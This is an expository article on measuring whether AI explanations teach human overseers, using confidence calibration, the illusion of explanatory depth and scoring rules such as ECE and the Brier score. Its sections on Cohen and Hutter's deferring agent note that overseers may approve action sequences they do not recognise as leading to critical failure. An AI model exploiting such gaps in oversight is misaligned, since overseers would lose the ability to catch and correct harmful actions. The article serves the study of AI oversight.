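# Overseers' Metacognitive Calibration as Evidence That an Explanation Transferred Knowledge

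## Why an overseer needs to know what they do not understand

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person has the final say over some of what an AI system does. The system proposes an action, and an overseer (usually a person, sometimes a weaker AI system) approves it, refuses it or passes it on. If the overseer lacks relevant knowledge, the system may supply an explanation, which can be anything from a sentence of reasons to a chart of the factors behind a prediction. The explanation succeeds as teaching if it transfers knowledge, meaning that the overseer learns something relevant to the decision and can use it on their own.

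It is hard to tell from outside whether an explanation has transferred knowledge, since an overseer can approve a sound action simply because the explanation sounded competent. One source of evidence is the overseer's metacognition, which is their awareness and management of their own thinking. Someone who has understood an explanation should have a better idea of what they still don't understand, and so of when to withhold approval.

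Overseers' mistakes about what they understand do more harm when a system acts than when it only answers questions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. A user who spots an error in a chatbot's reply can discard the reply, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent can delete a record, send a message or commit money, and the effects may persist whatever it does next. An unchecked assumption at step two also carries into every later step. An early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible, so an overseer who wrongly approves one may be unable to correct the mistake later.

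### An agent that defers to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes when a cautious system should hand over a decision. Its agent is a reinforcement learner, a program that chooses actions to maximise a numerical reward. The agent is idealised, and no computer could run it in full generality, but its rule for deferring is precise enough to study.

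The agent has many world-models, each a hypothesis about how its surroundings respond to its actions, and it updates the probability of each one with experience. At every step it selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan whose worst result under any of those models is best. A plan that does very well under nineteen models but disastrously under a twentieth is therefore judged by the disastrous result.

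Pessimism of this kind keeps the agent away from anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who may be a human or a known-safe policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). To settle whether to defer, the agent compares three numbers:

- X estimates what the mentor would achieve. The agent draws at random one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, with likelier models likelier to come up, and computes the long-run reward the mentor would collect if both were true.
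- Y is the worst-case value of the agent's own best cautious plan.
- Z is a random number, always above zero, which the agent draws afresh each time.

The agent defers if X is greater than Y plus Z. It also defers if Y is zero, regardless of X and Z. Y is zero when every available plan is worthless under at least one model in the set.

Values run from 0 to 1. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5, and Z is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 (an option Cohen and Hutter offer), the agent defers with a probability of 15%. If X were 0.6, the probability would be 5%. The agent is more likely to defer the more the mentor might gain over the cautious plan, and it is certain to defer only when Y is zero.

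Much of the safety proof depends on that zero case. For any disaster that has never happened and that nobody has described to the agent, one of its world-models matches reality perfectly until the disaster and predicts zero reward forever after. If the agent is pessimistic enough, this model stays in the set, and any plan whose next action causes the disaster has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan scores zero, defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never be the first to cause such an event, provided its world-models are rich enough to detect it. They also prove that the agent's long-run performance at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

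All of this depends on the mentor. The guaranteed level of performance is the mentor's own. The safety theorem exempts actions the mentor selects, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause one. Yet Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, which keeps the mathematics general. Whenever the agent defers, the mentor returns an action, however strange the situation. The scheme takes the mentor's policy as given and does not account for a mentor who does not understand the case.

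Cohen and Hutter see a related danger in other schemes, where a mentor watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. The mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to critical failure, even if it is so complicated that the mentor would never take it by accident. Their own agent avoids this problem by having the mentor act in its place. People choosing their own actions can stay fairly safe by sticking to what they know, but they lose that protection when they approve a machine's proposals, because a proposal may be something they would never have thought of.

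The gap in knowledge also arises with well-designed agents. In an informal discussion, Cohen and Hutter tentatively suggest that humans "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real given the humans' own observations. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to succeed where the humans fail. If they are right, a useful agent will regularly have good reasons that its mentor has missed, and somebody will want them explained.

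Later work has mostly refined the machine's side of the exchange. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help in situations unlike any it has seen, and does nearly as well as its mentor while gradually becoming self-sufficient. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), a trigger inside the agent lets a mentor policy take over. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, do without a mentor because one may not always be available. When a mentor is available but lacks the understanding to help, we need to look at the overseer's side as well.

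### Judging the case and judging the judgement

An overseer can respond to a proposal in four ways. They can approve it, refuse it, or defer to someone else, such as a colleague who knows the field. They can also ask for more, such as a fuller explanation, a trial run, or time to check.

Suppose an agent at a small company proposes to delete four thousand customer records as duplicates, and explains that each one shares an email address with another record. The office manager, who has to decide, makes the first-order judgement that the records are duplicates and should be deleted. Her second-order judgement is her confidence that the first is right. She puts it at 70%, because she vaguely remembers that some married couples use one address for two accounts.

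Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, call an explicit statement of confidence "a judging of one's own judgment". In an example they take from Peter Carruthers, a person judges that the leftmost of nine lines on a screen is the longest, but also judges that this may well be a mistake. The person has reached a verdict, so they are not ignorant in the ordinary sense, but they doubt that verdict. Katyal and Fleming distinguish this from doubt about outside events, such as whether interest rates will rise. The two are easy to mix up in oversight. "There is a 5% chance that this deletion destroys something valuable" is a statement about the records, while "I am 70% sure I have read this correctly" is a statement about the office manager's own judgment.

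The overseer can approve or refuse the deletion on her first-order judgement alone. She has to doubt that judgement somewhat to have a reason to call the sales team or ask the agent how many of the pairs have different first names. According to *Metacognitive Information Theory*, one of the main uses of confidence is to help determine whether a person should collect more information before committing. A refusal may mean that she thinks the deletion is wrong, or that she cannot tell and will not risk a step that nobody can undo.

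### Monitoring and control

The standard account of how self-assessment guides action comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide thinking into an object-level, where a person remembers, reasons and decides, and a meta-level, which contains a running model of that activity. Monitoring brings information up from the object-level and produces confidence, among other things. Control lets the meta-level start, continue or stop a process below. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control brings back no information, so a person who tries to direct their thinking without monitoring it doesn't know what they are directing. In the office manager's case, monitoring produces her 70% confidence, and control is what she does in response.

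*Knowing (Not) to Know* studies professionals who could delegate prediction tasks to an AI, and treats delegation as this kind of control decision. An overseer faces the reverse choice, because the AI has already passed the case to them, but that choice also depends on how well they monitor their own understanding.

People who misjudge their own learning can make bad decisions about when to stop studying. Nelson and Narens recount an experiment in which college students studied each item at their own pace, under instructions to continue until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. On the test they recalled 49%. Motivation may have played a part, and Nelson and Narens want more research on that, but the most straightforward interpretation is that the students felt ready before they were. One source of such errors, they suggest, is that people judge their learning by what is still in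 short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember later. An overseer who rates their own understanding seconds after reading an explanation is in much the same position. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry adds a second source. Ease of processing often goes along with being right, but when people reason in a hurry, answers that come to them easily can seem correct when they are not. A polished explanation could mislead an overseer in a similar way, since it is easy to process whether or not it is sound.

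Self-reports can still be useful. Nelson and Narens compare them to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, while specialists in optics study the telescope itself to learn what it shows accurately and what it distorts. Researchers can study an overseer's confidence as those specialists study the telescope, by comparing it with how often the overseer is right.

### Why calibration and sensitivity come apart

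That comparison can succeed or fail in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who correctly believes they got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones.

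*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a hypothetical person with good sensitivity and poor calibration. She gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and gives a confidence of 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is badly overconfident. But a colleague who knew her habits could find all her errors by looking for the answers she rated 80%.

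*Knowing (Not) to Know* describes the opposite case. A loan officer believes that she correctly predicted the creditworthiness of two out of three applicants, and she did. But she is equally confident in one right prediction and one wrong one, and she doubts the other right one. Her estimate of the total is exact but doesn't help her find the mistake, so an overseer like her knows how often she needs a second opinion but not on which predictions.

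Fleming and Lau point out that a large gap between someone's self-rating and their performance may come from a general habit of rating high or from an inability to tell how well they are doing. The answer to a single question, such as "how well do you understand this system?", cannot show which. Separating the two causes requires a rating for each case and a record of which judgements were right.

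### What a good explanation should do

The hypothesis is that a good explanation makes overseers right more often and better at telling when they are wrong. If the agent's explanation taught the office manager something about duplicate records, she should judge more deletions correctly, and her remaining mistakes should tend to be in cases she was unsure of.

A knowledge test is the usual way to check whether someone has learned something, but by itself it could miss the second half of the proposal. Suppose two overseers each judge 100 cases and get 80 right, so a test scores both at 80%. Each marks 30 cases as doubtful and sends them to a specialist. The first overseer's 30 include all 20 of her errors, so every decision she keeps is correct. The second overseer's doubts are unrelated to his errors, so on average his 30 include six of them and he lets the other 14 through.

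People who score higher on a test can even be worse at judging what they know. In 1979 Nelson and Narens compared three groups of 27 or 28 people who had learned the same kind of material in different ways. Everyone took a recall test, then predicted which of the unrecalled answers they were more likely to recognise. A multiple-choice test then checked the predictions.

| How the group learned | Delay before the test | Correct recall | People whose predictions ran the right way |
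|---|---|---|---|
| One look at each item | None | 35% | 63% (not significant) |
| Until one correct recall of each item | 1 week | 45% | 71% (marginal) |
| Until one correct recall of each item | 3 weeks | 25% | 86% (significant) |

The group with the lowest recall was the best judge of what it still partly remembered. Nelson and Narens concluded that people cannot monitor material that never properly reached long-term memory. If the same holds for explanations, better self-knowledge would be a sign that some of the explanation had reached long-term memory, which would support the proposal. The support is modest because the experiment concerned memorised items, Nelson and Narens had not published it before, and by their own account it could not separate the effect of more thorough learning from that of a longer delay.

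Self-knowledge cannot replace the test score either. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites earlier findings that the match between confidence and performance can improve because confidence changes, with no change in people's ability to do the task. An explanation that only lowered an overconfident overseer's confidence would improve their calibration without teaching them anything about the case. Sensitivity has the opposite problem, because it tends to rise with skill. Fleming and Lau observe that people who are guessing cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because they are right only by chance. A fair trial of the proposal therefore needs a judgement and a confidence rating from each overseer on every case, both with and without the explanation.

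## Asking overseers how well they understand

Researchers usually find out how confident an overseer is by asking, and a small change in the question can change what the answer means. Suppose the office manager has read the agent's explanation for deleting four thousand customer records. A researcher could ask her about four different things:

| Subject of the question | Possible wording | What to check the answer against |
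|---|---|---|
| Her understanding | How well do you understand how the agent finds duplicates, from 1 to 7? | Her score on a test, or the quality of her own explanation, but only roughly |
| Her judgement on this case | What is the chance, in per cent, that your decision on this deletion is right? | Whether her decisions were right, over many cases |
| Cases she has not seen | Of the next 20 proposals, how many will you judge correctly? | How many she gets right |
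| The AI | What is the chance that the agent is right? | The agent's own record |

Studies of AI explanations often ask people to rate their understanding or trust. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) point out in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* that researchers tend to collect these ratings once and give people little reason to reflect on them.

A researcher can score an overseer's answer for calibration only if it is an estimate of the overseer's own success rate, which a rating of understanding doesn't give. If an overseer rates her understanding 5 out of 7 and then gets 60% on a test, nobody can say whether 5 was too high. A researcher can check whether people with higher ratings do better, but that only tests whether the ratings rank people correctly, and two people may mean different things by a 5.

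An overseer's estimate of the agent's reliability is a success rate that a researcher can compare with the agent's record. This comparison measures how well she knows the agent, not how well she knows her own judgement. The two are easy to confuse when her job is to approve the agent's proposals. Suppose she knows nothing about duplicate records but knows that the agent is right nine times in ten. If she approves everything and says each time that she is 90% sure, her calibration is perfect even though the explanations have taught her nothing. To rule this out, a researcher can collect her decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or test her on cases where the agent gives none.

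A researcher can compare an overseer's confidence in a single decision, and her forecast for the next 20, with what she gets right. One mistake does not show that 70% was a bad estimate, so the researcher needs many decisions. The forecast has a similar weakness, because each overseer gives only one number for a whole batch. The researcher also has to say whether the agent's explanations will be available for those 20 cases. A forecast for cases without them is more useful, because the overseer can then rely only on what she learned.

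### Scales and wording

Chromik and colleagues usefully asked participants how confident they were in each of their test answers, but on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". A 4 on that scale doesn't correspond to any success rate, so nobody can score the ratings for calibration.

A scale from 0 to 100 can have the same problem. In Colombatto and Fleming (2026), *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, people decided which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated their confidence in the choice on a slider from 0 (no confidence at all) to 100 (a great deal). Guessing would be right half the time, so as a probability, 0 would mean certainty of having picked the wrong image. Most people who chose 0 presumably meant that they were guessing. That did no harm in an experiment about how people perceive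 confidence, but it would distort a calibration score. An overseer who chooses between approving and refusing needs a percentage scale with "pure guess" marked at 50. Even then, people may overstate or understate their confidence unless the researcher uses a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

The same experiments show why questions about the overseer should be kept separate from questions about the AI. In a later phase, participants watched other people and artificial agents make choices like these, and estimated how confident each agent was. They consistently rated the AI agents as more confident than the humans, even when they behaved identically. An overseer who forms this impression could easily let it affect her rating of her own understanding. Colombatto and Fleming tested beforehand whether participants knew which question they would be answering, and studies of oversight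 could do the same.

The word "understand" is itself ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. People who rate their understanding of a device may likewise be rating whether they can use it, and their ratings fall when the wording directs them to the mechanism. The office manager might say she understands the deletion because she knows it will remove duplicates, but she may not know how the agent decides that two records belong to the same customer.

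### Rate, explain, rate again

People overrate their understanding even when researchers define the scale carefully. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) developed the standard way of showing this, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes step by step:

1. The researchers taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
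3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step led to the next.
4. They answered a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People rated their understanding higher before writing their explanations than after. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). People who have forgotten a capital find out immediately because no name comes to mind, but people who half understand a zipper can feel they understand it until they have to say what the slider does to the teeth.

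Later researchers found the illusion in experts and in children, and for political policies as well as machines. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, people who were asked to explain how a policy works became less confident that they understood it, while people who listed their reasons for a position did not. The same paper reported that explaining a policy made people's attitudes more moderate. That result has not replicated consistently, according to *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, but the fall in self-rated understanding did replicate in a much larger sample. The difference between mechanisms and reasons matters in oversight because the office manager could give several good reasons for approving the deletion (it saves money, the agent has been reliable, the sales team complains about duplicates) without discovering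 that she can't say how the agent finds the duplicates.

### Explanations from an AI system

Chromik and colleagues applied the procedure to people reading explanations of an AI model. Participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. The explanations were Shapley values, which take the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one applicant and divide it among the applicant's characteristics. For example, the average predicted risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Red shading marked characteristics that raised the risk, and blue marked those that lowered it.

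Forty people, whom the researchers recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107 did the study online by themselves. Everyone rated their understanding several times from 1 to 7, and the researchers explained what 1, 4 and 7 meant. These are the average ratings:

| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
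| After seeing predictions without explanations | (skipped) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the model's output for new applicants. On average, people with a moderator got 2.85 of the eight questions right and people online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Yet a rating of 4 was supposed to mean that a person understood the relative importance of the different characteristics.

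The explanations raised the online group's ratings at first, but by the end the ratings were lower than before the participants had seen any explanation. Writing out how the model behaves lowered ratings significantly only in the group with a moderator, perhaps because those participants spent about 11 minutes on it and the online group spent less than 7. Taking the test didn't lower ratings significantly in either group. People got most of the questions wrong and didn't notice until they saw the results. The online group did worse than the moderated group but was more confident in its answers.

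The ratings in the last row of the table are weak evidence of self-knowledge because participants gave them after the researchers had told them how many of the eight loan requests they had predicted correctly. Someone who lowered their rating may just have been repeating their score. The experiment also cannot show whether the explanations taught anybody anything, because everyone who took the test had seen them.

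The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* divided 102 university students into three groups and asked each student to explain the answers to four questions. One group first got information by asking a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned answers that the researchers had fixed in advance. Another group read the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group read nothing. Students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations, and then rated them.

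The chatbot group had the largest gap between students' predictions and their later self-ratings. It also wrote less accurate explanations than the group that read the same texts directly. Since the texts were identical, something about getting them from a chatbot must have caused the difference. The result is preliminary, with only about 34 students per group if the groups were equal. The accuracy finding is firmer than the gap because independent coders judged the explanations, while the gap compares two self-assessments.

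### What the drop in ratings measures

The usual interpretation of these experiments is that explaining something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of it. If so, the drop in an overseer's self-rating would be a convenient measure of how far they had overrated their understanding of an AI system's explanation. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by having people explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of several.

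In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them, and rated all six again. The second added a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining a device. The third kept the control group but used a wider range of topics, including how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. The table gives the average drop in ratings on the seven-point scale.

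| Experiment | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | (none) |
| 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure that they understood helicopters. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that an unrelated explanation works better than a related one, because the pattern varied by item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers felt they understood speedometers better and the other items worse.

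The control group's ratings fell too, although copying a paragraph about a bedroom teaches people nothing about zippers. Meyers and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people may reconsider when they have more time, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Earlier studies had mostly found no drop in their control groups, so the size of this effect is uncertain, but in the second experiment the control group's drop was about half as large as the drop for the item people had explained.

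A fall in self-rated understanding can therefore have at least three sources: giving a second rating, a general loss of confidence, and the discovery of a specific gap. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the same university, found some evidence for the third. It used ChatGPT to grade people's explanations and compared how well people thought they understood an item with how well they explained it. The difference correlated with the drop in their ratings, but only for items they had explained. The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that subject and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most others.

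Suppose the office manager tries to explain the agent's method and then lowers her rating from 5 to 4. Some of that drop might have happened if she had only rated herself twice, and some if she had explained how a zipper works instead. She may have become more cautious in general without getting any better at telling which of her decisions to doubt.

Chromik and colleagues had no control group of this kind. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain their main result, because the online group's ratings hardly changed over two further rounds and then fell by one point when the test results appeared. The moderated group's smaller drop after writing is harder to interpret.

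### Where the feeling of understanding comes from

People cannot directly observe how much they understand, so they go by signs that usually accompany understanding, such as fluency, the ease with which they take something in. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for a simple model. Participants judged statements about information that the explanation gave and information that it left out. For instance, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse a decision. It does not show how much each characteristic matters, although readers may think it does.

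People best understood lists of the most important characteristics and pictures of how the model divides up its cases, but these were also the explanations they read too much into. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not when the question was about information the explanation gave, but less confident when it was about information the explanation left out. A low confidence rating was therefore a useful warning sign in the first case and a misleading one in the second.

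People may also judge their understanding by how familiar an explanation feels. Someone who rereads an explanation can mistake recognising it for being able to reproduce it. Chromik and colleagues, summarising Rozenblit and Keil, describe two related confusions. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have observed, and those who can name the parts of a system tend to assume that they know how the parts work together. The office manager may feel comfortable with the next proposal only because they know the terms "matching field" and "merge rule" from earlier ones.

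According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe that they know whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI system, especially if they regard the source as an authority. Overseers who still have the explanation open on the screen may likewise mistake access to it for knowledge. Meyers and colleagues also point to social pressure, citing work in which people overrated their understanding of inflation more than of the stock market, apparently because they thought they ought to understand inflation. If so, overseers whose job is to understand an AI system may be under more pressure than most to say that they do.

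### When to ask

These results suggest an order for a study that is meant to find out what an explanation did for its readers.

1. Before the explanation, overseers judge a set of cases and state a probability for each judgement. This gives the researcher a baseline for both accuracy and confidence.
2. One group then reads the explanation, and a comparison group reads something irrelevant of the same length. Both groups give the same number of ratings, so that any effect of being asked twice shows up in both.
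3. After the explanation and before the test, overseers forecast how many new cases they will judge correctly without help. A delay makes this a harder test of what they have kept.
4. During the test, overseers state their confidence straight after each judgement, and the researcher holds back all results until the end. Confidence after feedback mostly reflects the feedback.
5. Ratings of understanding and written explanations come last. Writing an explanation can itself teach people something, and it lowers confidence even about unrelated matters, so if it came earlier the researcher could not separate its effects from those of the AI's explanation.

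An organisation that approves real proposals has a different aim, and should put the writing first. If, before deciding, the office manager writes down how the agent identified the duplicates, she may notice a gap while she can still ask about it. In the lending study, 85% of the people with a moderator and 69% of those online agreed that the whole procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. The office manager would have to write an explanation for each important decision, since Meyers and colleagues suspect that explaining something lowers confidence only briefly. She should also describe the mechanism, because listing reasons for approving would probably leave her just as confident as before.

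## Scoring whether confidence matches the success rate

Once overseers have stated their confidence in each judgement as a percentage, a researcher can compare those percentages with which judgements were correct. Researchers commonly use three measures, which do not always rank the same overseer best.

Suppose three overseers each approve or refuse 100 actions proposed by an AI agent. Each is right on 70, and they differ only in confidence.

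- A says 70% every time.
- B says 90% on 50 cases and is right on 45 of them. On the other 50 cases B says 50% and is right on 25.
- C says 90% every time.

In the formulas below, n is the number of judgements. The confidence in judgement i is pᵢ, written as a proportion, so 70% is 0.7. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong.

### Three measures

The signed confidence gap is average confidence minus the proportion right:

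gap = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)

A positive gap means overconfidence. C has a gap of +0.20, or 20 percentage points. A has a gap of zero, and so does B, whose confidence averages 70%.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the signed gap. A fourth overseer might say 90% on half the cases and 50% on the other half, as B does, but be right on 35 of the 50 cases in each half. The gap would again be zero, although this overseer would be 20 points overconfident on the first half and 20 points underconfident on the second.

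Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts the judgements into bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and finds the average confidence cₖ and the proportion right aₖ in each bin k. ECE is the average size of the difference, with each bin weighted by the number of judgements nₖ in it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

With bins of ten points, A and B have an ECE of 0, while C and the fourth overseer have an ECE of 0.20. ECE has no sign, so it cannot show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) therefore reported the signed gap alongside ECE in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*.

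The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. C reports 90% confidence in each of 100 judgements and gets 70 right. Each right judgement adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 25, and dividing by 100 gives 0.25, the same score as someone who claims to be guessing by always saying 50%.

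| Overseer | Signed gap | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Only the Brier score separates A from B.

### Why honesty pays under the Brier score

Suppose an overseer believes that she has a 70% chance of being right about a case. She might report a higher number to look decisive, or a lower one to look modest. If her true chance of being right is p and she reports q, her expected Brier score is

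p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right stays the same whatever number she reports. The second is zero only if she reports her true chance. If that chance is 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 when she reports 70% and 0.25 when she reports either 50% or 90%. Siegert (2013) states more generally in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* that any departure from a forecaster's best estimate makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

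The squaring is essential. If researchers used the plain distance between confidence and outcome, the same overseer, who is right 70% of the time, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. If B is right 70% of the time, B could report 70% confidence in every case, concealing which cases seemed doubtful, and still get a perfect score of 0.

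*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used another proper scoring rule. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they had not read, after hearing arguments from people or AI systems that had read it. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round of argument. Before that penalty, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored −0.15, one who put 50% on it scored −1, and one who put 10% on it scored −3.3. This rule penalises confident mistakes far more than the Brier score, whose penalty for a single judgement never exceeds 1. The screen showed judges what they would score if either answer proved correct, so they did not have to calculate it.

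### Splitting the Brier score

Siegert sets out a way of dividing the Brier score into three parts, which Murphy published in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To find them, the researcher groups all the judgements that an overseer made with the same confidence. As before, cₖ is the confidence in group k, aₖ is the proportion of judgements in that group that were right, and a is the proportion right overall.

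- Reliability is (1/n) Σ nₖ(cₖ − aₖ)², the average squared distance between what the overseer said and how often they were right. Despite the name, a low value is good.
- Resolution is (1/n) Σ nₖ(aₖ − a)². It is high if the overseer's success rate differs a lot from one confidence level to another, which makes it one measure of metacognitive sensitivity.
- Uncertainty is a(1 − a). It depends only on how often the overseer was right, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three overseers.

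| Overseer | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

B's success rate is 20 points above average on half of the cases and 20 points below average on the other half, which gives a resolution of 0.04. C's overconfidence of 20 points worsens C's score by the same amount that resolution improves B's.

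A is perfectly calibrated but was as confident in the 30 wrong judgements as in the 70 right ones, so nobody can use A's confidence to find the mistakes. B also made 30 errors, but 25 of them were in the half of the judgements that B was less sure about. On the AUROC2 measure, A scores at chance and B scores well above it.

Pavlovic's *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the same example for a machine. If seven pictures out of ten show a cat, a classifier that says "cat, 70%" every time has an ECE of zero. Something similar may have happened in the debate study. When the researchers included the judges' confidence from every turn, ECE was lowest in the debates between AI systems. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues attribute this to the many turns on which judges said 50–60%, a range where they were better calibrated than elsewhere. People who say they are nearly guessing can be well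 calibrated without having learned much.

The Brier score mixes skill with self-knowledge. Someone who is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.09, far better than B, without knowing which judgements are wrong. If an explanation improves overseers' Brier scores, the researcher needs to split the score into its three parts to find out why. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that strictly proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes allow such a split in general, so the logarithmic score can be split too.

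Yang, Thompson and Bland (2012), in *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure*, used several of these measures to assess clinical judgements. They asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 students to decide whether each of 25 simulated patients was at risk of a critical event, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Students | Experienced nurses |
|---|---|---|
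| Proportion right | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Average confidence | 72.7% | 80.1% |
| Signed gap, in points | −1.05 | +6.56 |
| Reliability term (median) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Resolution divided by uncertainty (median) | 0.198 | 0.192 |

Experience made the nurses more confident without making them more accurate. The two groups did not differ on the reliability term, and both tended to give ratings that were too extreme. The students' errors largely cancelled out, so their gap between confidence and accuracy was almost zero, which makes them look better calibrated than they were.

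B would score 0.19 on the last row, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because 25 judgements per person are very few. A nurse who used five confidence levels would score about 0.17 on average by chance, even if her confidence had nothing to do with her accuracy. Siegert explains that the usual estimates of reliability and resolution are biased, and that corrections reduce the bias without removing it.

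### The choice of bins

ECE depends partly on where the researcher sets the bin boundaries. If the researcher put all of the fourth overseer's judgements into one bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and the proportion correct would both be 70%, and ECE would fall from 0.20 to zero.

Less extreme binning choices also change the ECE. Pavlovic works through nine predictions by a classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and toads. Their ECE is 0.104 with five bins and 0.18 with ten, or 0.24 with ten if the one prediction of exactly 70% goes into the higher bin instead of the lower one.

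Predictions often fall exactly on the boundary between two bins, because people and language models both tend to give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined a language model that mostly reported confidence of 90, 95 or 100, and found that changing from 10 bins to 20 shifted the model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

ECE also tends to be too high when there are few judgements. The proportion right in each bin will differ somewhat from the stated confidence by luck, and ECE counts every difference as an error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 predictions each time and 15 bins. ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. A perfectly calibrated overseer who spread 100 judgements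 evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100% would score about 0.07.

According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), ECE falls as the number of data points grows, even if calibration stays the same. Comparing groups of different sizes is therefore risky. In the debate study, judges had an ECE of 0.11 over 154 debates between humans and 0.17 over 96 sessions with a single human adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The difference in sample size probably explains only a small part of that gap, but it favours the debates.

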